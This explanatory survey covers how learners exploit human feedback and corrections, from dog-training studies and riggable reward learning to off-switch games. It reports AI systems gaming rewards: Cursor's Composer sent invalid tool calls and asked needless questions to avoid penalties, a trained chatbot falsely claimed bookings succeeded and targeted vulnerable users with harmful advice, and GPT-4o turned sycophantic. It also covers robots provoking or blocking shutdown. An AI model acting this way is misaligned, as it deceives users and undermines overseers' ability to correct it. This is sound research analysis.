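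A teacher might give less praise once the dog has learned the route. In a test of this, 37 people trained one dog for eight days. The dog's moves were fixed in advance so that it seemed to improve, and on the last day it walked around the loop. The responses still added up to +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 people gave a positive total. In a longer version, the dog did the task perfectly for seven days before walking the loop. The average total was then 0.19, not significantly different from zero, so people do reduce their praise over time, but slowly.

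In three further studies with 180 people each, the learners really did respond to the feedback. Each person trained one of six programs for ten days of up to ten moves. Four of the programs tried to maximise the feedback as a reward. The other two treated it as evidence of the policy π* that the teacher had in mind:

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) · Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

The training history is h, and fᵢ is the feedback for action aᵢ in state sᵢ. These programs treat praise as evidence that a move was correct, so they gain nothing by collecting more of it for a move they have already learned is correct.

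People taught the whole task to the programs that used feedback as evidence. The programs that maximised reward learned to stay on the path, but they often kept collecting praise there instead of entering the house. The better these programs were at maximising reward, the harder they tended to be to teach. The teachers did not adapt by giving them less praise. In the first of these studies, they gave more praise for steps along the way to programs that could plan ahead, which were among the best at exploiting that praise. The overall pattern held when the learner was a virtual child and the teacher could only praise or scold.

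The programs that maximised reward could learn the task. Simulated teachers taught all six programs by giving a large reward for reaching the house and punishing wrong turns. The problem was that people praised the learner to tell it that it was doing well, but the program treated the praise as reward to be maximised.

These were simple tasks in which extra moves did not lower the learner's score. If each step subtracted 0.2, a six-step loop that earned 1 would lose 0.2 overall, and the dog would go into the house. A push on a robot's arm also counts as a reward only if the designer makes it one. RLIF gives only penalties, so no cycle of mistakes and corrections can earn more than zero.

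The risk is greater for a robot that gets a reward whenever its overseer approves of a repair. A robot arm that earned a point for accepting each push, and nothing for choosing the right path at the start, would have a reason to keep making the same mistake. The designer can prevent this by giving each situation a fixed score for how good it is and rewarding the robot by the change in score. The robot then loses as much by going wrong as it gains by recovering, so it earns nothing overall by leaving a situation and returning to it.

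### Choosing what to learn

Even a learner that treats feedback as evidence may be able to choose which evidence it gets. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent's answer becomes the child's goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 by the banker's standard, and success as a doctor is worth 1 by the doctor's. If the child knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor", they can choose their goal by choosing whom to ask.

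Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the learner's actions can change the goal it should expect to end up with. The learner has a reason to use this power when it scores its plans by that final goal:

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R(h)

Here h is everything that happens under policy π, and P(R | h) is the probability that the learning process assigns to reward function R after h. A policy can score well by achieving a goal or by making the learner adopt a goal that is easier to achieve. In the example, the child should ask their mother even if asking her loses a point whichever career they choose, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than the 1 they would get by asking their father.

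Armstrong and colleagues tested this with Q-learning in a small grid world. Money and a stethoscope lay one step from the start in opposite directions, and each move reduced the score by 0.1. In one version, the mother always said "banker". The agent walked over to her, asked and came back for the money, scoring 9.5, although going straight to the money would have scored 9.9. It provoked feedback it could already predict because its learning process did not count her answer until it had asked.

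In another version, both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent took the money without asking anyone. It still gave each goal a probability of one half, so it valued taking the money at 4.9. That choice scored −0.1 under the goal its parents would have given it.

### Why a correct Bayesian model prevents rigging

Neither kind of behaviour would help a learner that uses Bayes' rule with a correct model of the person. Suppose its current belief that the person has preferences θ is b(θ), and it is considering an action u_r. It expects each possible push u_h with probability

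P(u_h | u_r) = Σ P(u_h | u_r; θ) b(θ)

where the sum runs over all possible θ. After seeing the push, its new belief will be

b′(θ) = P(u_h | u_r; θ) b(θ) / P(u_h | u_r)

To find the belief it should expect to hold, the learner multiplies each possible b′(θ) by the probability of the push that leads to it, and adds the results. The denominator cancels:

Σ P(u_h | u_r) b′(θ) = Σ P(u_h | u_r; θ) b(θ) = b(θ)

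These sums run over all possible pushes, including no push. For each θ, the probabilities of the pushes add up to 1, so the expected belief equals the present one for every action. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

For example, suppose the mug-carrying arm is 70% sure that the person wants the high path. If it takes that path, it has a 70% chance of silence, which would make it certain of "high", and a 30% chance of a push, which would make it certain of "low". Its average belief in "high" afterwards is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, the same as before. The arm can choose how much to learn, but it can't expect to move its belief in a chosen direction. It also can't gain by avoiding an answer it could get without giving anything up, because decisions made with more information are at least as good on average.

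The protection disappears if the arm takes corrections at face value. Suppose it can start on a path so high that everyone pushes it down. The correct model gives this push the same probability for both kinds of person, so the belief stays at one half. An arm that treats every downward push as a sign that the person wants the low path can always make itself certain of "low" by starting that high.

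To give the learner a reason to provoke a correction, suppose that in the second round the low path is worth 20 to someone who wants it, and the high path is still worth 10 to someone who wants that. In the first round, the path that is far too high is worth 2 after accounting for a push and the person's effort.

| First path | What an arm that takes pushes at face value expects | What it really averages |
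|---|---|---|
| Far too high | 2 + 20 = 22 | 2 + 11 = 13 |
| High or low | 21 | 21 |
| Middle | 18 | 18 |

The arm expects 20 in the second round because by then it will believe that the person wants the low path. But half the people want the high path and will push again, leaving 2, so the second round averages 11. The arm has provoked a correction that teaches it something false and makes its plan look better.

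This happens because the arm has a learning rule that it can steer and it scores the second round by its future belief. If it scored the second round by its present belief, it would give the path that is far too high a value of 13 and avoid it. With a correct Bayesian model, both ways of scoring give the same answer.

Losey and colleagues' robot has only part of the problem. Any push towards the table raises the weight the robot gives to closeness, however high the arm was. But the robot ignores future pushes when it plans, so it has no incentive to provoke a particular correction. A designer could create that incentive by adding a planner that predicts pushes while keeping the same learning rule.

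A process can also pass the expected-belief test and still be open to manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program whose goal depends on a coin flip. It normally wants white to win if it plays white and black to win if it plays black. Before the flip, it can reverse this, so that it wants its own side to lose. White winning and black winning are still equally likely to be its goal, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program makes the switch. Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition, *uninfluenceable* learning, in which the right goal must depend only on facts about the world that the learner cannot change. Feedback can then only reveal the goal.

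One way to do this is to define the goal by what the person would have said if the learner had followed a fixed default policy. In the grid world, the default was to ask the mother. In a version where the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. Its expected reward was 5.2, but it averaged only 2.45 by the mother's standard, while an agent with the default-based goal averaged 5.0.

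This is harder to apply to a person who corrects a robot while it works, because the robot would have to infer how the person would have responded to something it did not do. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify as it runs "will almost certainly be riggable".

The expected-belief result also holds only if θ stays fixed. If the robot can change what the person wants, it can also change what it should expect to learn. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) makes a related point about cars that explain manoeuvres or prepare drivers to take control. These cars help shape the behaviour they observe, so what they can infer from it depends on how they prompted it.

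### Safe limits on probing

A designer who accepts some probing can still limit the harm it does. Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, point out that an information bonus can make a mission too expensive if it is too large and suppress useful learning if it is too small. Their system treats probing as a separate decision, which it makes as follows:

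1. It calculates a backup path that is safe for every possible value of the unknown quantities.
2. It generates more informative paths that leave the backup and later rejoin it.
3. It rejects any path that it cannot prove safe.
4. It rejects any path that would take the mission over budget.
5. It follows the remaining path that promises the greatest reduction in uncertainty, with a preference for learning early. If none remains, it stays on the backup.

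The budget test is

J_spent + J_backup + ΔJ ≤ B

J_spent is the cost so far, J_backup is the cost of finishing the mission on the backup path, and ΔJ is the extra cost of the informative path. B is the cost limit for the whole mission.

The first version controls a simulated quadrotor with uncertain aerodynamics. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a racing car whose tyre grip is uncertain. The planner tests a path against sampled possibilities and allows a small, fixed chance of failure.

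In the mug example, the middle path could serve as the backup. Trying the high path gives up 1 point on average in the first round, but 5 if the guess is wrong. A limit of 2 on the average loss would allow the probe, while a limit of 2 on the worst loss would forbid it, so the designer has to decide which loss to limit.

Such guarantees are much harder to give about people, because a proof has to cover everything a person might do. Work on driving limits risk instead. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), a car trying to merge chooses manoeuvres that should reveal another driver's intentions. It also limits its conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. In one illustrated merge, the first probe raises the car's estimate of the probability that the driver is aggressive.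 After further probing, the driver yields and the car merges.

The method relies on the probes to influence the driver as well as to inform the car. This may be a sensible way to merge, since drivers often negotiate for space. But it would be a poor way to learn what an overseer wants, because a robot that pressed its overseer until they gave in could record the concession as a preference.

Limits on collisions also don't restrict how often people have to react. Feng suggests judging cars by whether drivers understand them, rely on them appropriately and can act in time when needed. The designer of a robot that learns from corrections could also limit how many it may provoke, and in the mug example one correction would be enough.

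## Does a learner avoid the correction instead of the mistake?

A system can draw fewer corrections by making fewer mistakes, settling for behaviour nobody bothers to correct, hiding its mistakes, or stopping the overseer from stepping in. A count of interventions doesn't show which of these happened.

### Driving so as to need fewer emergency manoeuvres

*SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) studies a self-driving car whose overseer is a safety program called a *shield*. Before each move, the shield checks whether anything another driver might do next could take the car out of a set of safe states. If so, it replaces the move with an emergency manoeuvre. These manoeuvres keep the car safe, but they are often harsh and slow it down. A planner that doesn't account for the shield triggers it more often than necessary.

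SHARP includes the shield in the plan. It looks for the policy π that minimises the expected total of

ℓ(x, u), where u = S(x, π(x, b))

Here ℓ is the cost of each step, x is the position and speed of both cars, and b is the car's belief about what the other driver wants. S is the shield, which lets safe moves through and replaces the rest. The planner therefore counts the cost of every override it foresees. Solving the problem exactly is infeasible, so SHARP builds a tree of up to 70 possible situations, updates the belief along each branch, and uses a QMDP estimate for everything beyond the tree. Solving the planning problem took about 60 milliseconds on average.

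Hu and colleagues tested SHARP on overtaking and on a road junction, with 50 runs of each. The other driver followed a path recorded on real roads in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. All the planners had the same shield and predicted the other driver's behaviour in the same way. On average, SHARP performed at least 16% better than a state-of-the-art planner that did not predict overrides. In one overtaking run, SHARP predicted that the driver ahead would move to the right, followed in the left lane without triggering the shield, and passed when a gap opened. A planner that only penalised getting too close triggered more overrides and took a less efficient path.

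A recorded driver can't react to the car, and SHARP's planner assumes that people don't. But SHARP also did better in 50 more runs with a simulated driver who did react.

This kind of avoidance is useful because the shield responds to real danger and the car can't influence the shield. The car also has to reach a destination, so it can't do well just by avoiding the shield's corrections.

### A lander that stays in the air

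A learner with no task of its own can avoid interventions in useless ways. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa trained a simulated lunar lander with a supervisor who stopped it if it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF, which penalises only interventions, taught the lander never to approach the ground.

They explain this with geometry. A policy can be described by the share of time it spends on each action in each situation, and the possible combinations of shares form a solid with flat faces. The mug example has only three actions, so the shape is a triangle whose corners represent always taking the high, middle or low path. The intervention rate is a weighted sum of the shares, so it is lowest at a corner, along an edge or across a whole face.

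A person who wants the high path never pushes a learner whose policy lies on the edge between "always high" and "always middle", where a trip is worth from 7 to 10. If the person also pushed on the middle path, only the "always high" policy would avoid pushes.

Pronovost and colleagues propose starting from a prior policy π₀, which might come from imitating demonstrations, and staying close to it. Their method, RIFT, gives each step the reward

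−φ(s, a) − ω·D(π, π₀)

where φ is the probability of an intervention, D measures how far the new policy's choices are from the old one's, and ω is small. RIFT removes the behaviour that draws interventions and otherwise changes as little as it can. If the prior policy took the high path 60% of the time, the middle path 10% and the low path 30%, RIFT would drop the low path and take the high one about 86% of the time. But a prior policy that mostly took the middle path would go on doing so.

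These are the lander's success rates with different supervisors:

| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the lander at once | 62% | 99% |
| Stops it 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Has a 99% chance of a false alarm in each run | 59% | 61% |

RIFT needs a prior policy that contains information about the task. Pronovost and colleagues tried giving it a policy that had learned only from interventions and succeeded almost half the time, but RIFT made no meaningful improvement. They also prove that no fixed way of choosing among intervention-free policies is best for every task. All their supervisors were programs, so the figures don't show how well RIFT would work with people.

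A learner can also come to avoid interventions that carry no penalty. In another of their tests, training treated an emergency stop as the end of all future reward, so the lander learned to avoid stops even with the penalty set to zero, and its success rate collapsed. They fixed this by crediting the lander with the estimated value of the state it would have reached next.

### How much the person will tolerate

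If the mug-carrying arm's only aim is to avoid pushes, it will take the middle path in every round, because that is the only path certain not to lead to a push at the start.

When the middle path is worth 7, this could look like caution. If it were worth only 5, and a push there still left 5 after the person's effort, a short-sighted person would gain nothing by pushing and would tolerate the arm's choice. An arm that counted both the repair and the effort would prefer the high or low path even in the last round, because those average 6. The arm that only avoids pushes would stay on the middle path and collect 50 over ten rounds, while an arm that committed to the high or low path would average 96. It would leave the middle path only if that path's value fell below 5, when the person would start pushing.

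An arm that plans as if nobody will push also prefers the middle path at any value above 5. The designer can tell it apart from an arm that avoids pushes by restoring the value to 7 and making pushes so easy that the person also pushes on the middle path. The arm that avoids pushes would then start on the high or low path, while the arm that ignores them would still start on the middle one.

### Assistants that learn from users' reactions

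Companies now train software on the reactions of the people who use it, which gives it opportunities to avoid bad reactions. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, used this to good effect in a feature that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

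0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should therefore make no suggestion when p is below a quarter. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

A high acceptance rate is not always a good sign, though. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on this rate could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much of the accepted text programmers keep.

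Cursor's coding assistant, Composer, learned less helpful ways to avoid bad reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a system that turns users' reactions into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts could never lower its reward. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that deleting interrupted histories can cause this kind of bias. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid requests as failures.

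Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. It could lose reward for an unwanted edit but not for code it never wrote. Some of these questions were probably useful, but the reward had no point at which asking became worse than editing, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, which evidently had not penalized questions enough.

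These are a company's accounts of its own product, not controlled experiments. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the problem more directly with simulated users. In one test, a language model tried to book travel with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the tool's output, and they tended to give bad feedback when the model mentioned the error. After training on this feedback, the model claimed that bookings had succeeded, tried to talk users out of their trips, or carried on as if it had not yet tried to book.

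In another test, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users and give them harmful advice, while behaving normally with everyone else. An overseer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

It is harder to tell whether a system is seeking praise or avoiding criticism when the same signal carries both. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, validating users' doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Most tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like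 it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to attract heart reactions, which users often add when a conversation ends warmly. The most heavily trained version clearly learned to seek this praise. It received 28% more hearts, but it also began to end conversations unnecessarily. The model that predicted these reactions sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users tend not to react well to them. Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to counteract this.

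### The off-switch game

A system could also avoid corrections by making them impossible. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would choose to leave its off switch working. The robot's aim is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is. It has three options:

- act at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it
- announce the act and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the robot off
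- switch itself off, which is worth 0

Suppose the act is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth, on average, 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits and the person never makes a mistake, only a good act goes ahead, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could be good or bad. Waiting helps because the person's decision depends on whether the act is good. If lightning hit the switch half the time instead, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act at once.

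People do make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε, waiting is worth

0.6(1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

Let p be the robot's confidence that the act is good, and ε the probability that the person is wrong. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10ε. A robot that is more than 50% confident should therefore wait only if ε is less than 1 − p, meaning that the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot. At 60% confidence, for example, acting is worth 2, and waiting is worth more than that as long as ε is below 0.4.

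| Robot's confidence | Act at once | Wait for an unerring person | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

Learning from a person's decisions can therefore remove the robot's reason to accept them. Suppose the person is wrong 10% of the time and allows an act once. By Bayes' rule, the robot's confidence in the act rises from 0.6 to 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93. The robot's chance of being wrong is then about 7%, lower than the person's 10%, so next time it will go ahead without waiting.

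The robot also needs less reason to skip the question if asking takes up the person's time. At a confidence of 0.6, asking is better unless the interruption takes 4 or more points from the person. At a confidence of 0.95, acting without asking is better even if the interruption takes only half a point.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose belief about the act's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

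Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·P(C)

E[π′] measures how strongly the chance that the person allows the act rises with the act's value, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and the person judges well. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to every kind of belief and human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

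Ignoring the person can be the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. The danger is an overconfident robot. Making the robot less confident than the evidence warrants would keep it open to correction but make it less useful. They also note that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself.

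### A robot with the wrong sign

In the off-switch game, the robot may be unsure what the person wants, but it has to be unsure about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error breaks this condition. A robot can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky route is worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which.

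One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates the risky route's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54, so it takes that route whatever the person recommends. This loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases earn at most 2 each, so the overall average can't be higher than −0.6.

Adding an off switch on the risky route doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot is still unsure about θ, but it rates carrying on as better whatever θ is, so an order to shut down can't change its decision.

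Carey then makes the robot obey shutdown orders automatically. The person can recommend the safe route and shut down any robot that takes the risky one. This earns 1 from each working robot and 0 from each faulty one, an average of 0.9. But if another route bypasses the place where the switch works, a faulty robot will take it.

Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown creates other problems. A large reward makes working robots shut down too. If the reward only equals what the robot expects to get by continuing, small details determine whether it accepts shutdown. It will accept if bypassing shutdown would slightly reduce its total reward, and bypass shutdown if doing so would slightly increase it.

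One reply is to make the robot uncertain about its own programming as well. Carey objects that it would then need to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and that the calculations would be intractable. Another proposal, which Carey takes from Milli and colleagues, is to have the robot follow orders for a trial period and trust its own judgement only if its model predicted those orders well. This could catch many errors, but not all. If the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one, it may record both as the same action, predict the person's orders perfectly, and then choose the bad one.

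Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the program is wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks such a system could probably be described within the theory of assistance games, so Carey objects only to relying on uncertainty alone.

### Deference that does not depend on doubt

Researchers have since disagreed about how much uncertainty helps. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, in its model, a robot must be uncertain to leave its off switch working if the person may make mistakes. Carey's example shows that uncertainty alone is not enough.

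Training that rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown may also plausibly give a robot a stable habit of accepting correction, an argument that *The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Growing confidence about what the person wants would not necessarily weaken this habit. *The Oversight Game* treats the off-switch game as a special case of its own model, in which a system learns from its rewards when to defer. But training can only penalise the evasion that the designer detects. Cursor, for example, had to find Composer's broken requests before it could penalise them.

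Without such training, even a slight preference about shutdown can lead an agent to block or cause its own shutdown. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can press their own shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. If it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, it will reliably prevent a press. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will press the button itself. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds similar options to an assistance game, where the system can block or cause a shutdown, and requires a safe system to do neither.

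*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a related negative result for agents that only maximise expected reward. In its model, shutting down yields no reward, while disasters yield a small positive reward because the designer specified the reward badly. Such an agent would score better by remaining in a disaster than by shutting down.

### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

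Even a person who reasons perfectly may lack information that the system has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that can run a piece of code to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

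| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running it averages −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages 2, for an overall average of 1. The assistant can do better by asking only about the newer code and running the older code without asking, since the worst result there is −1. This averages (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though both have the same goal and the person reasons without error.

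If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person could approve only the matching combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, it can leave every decision to the person without lowering the result. Partial remedies are less reliable, and in some of the paper's examples the assistant defers less often when the person has more information or when the two can exchange only a limited message.
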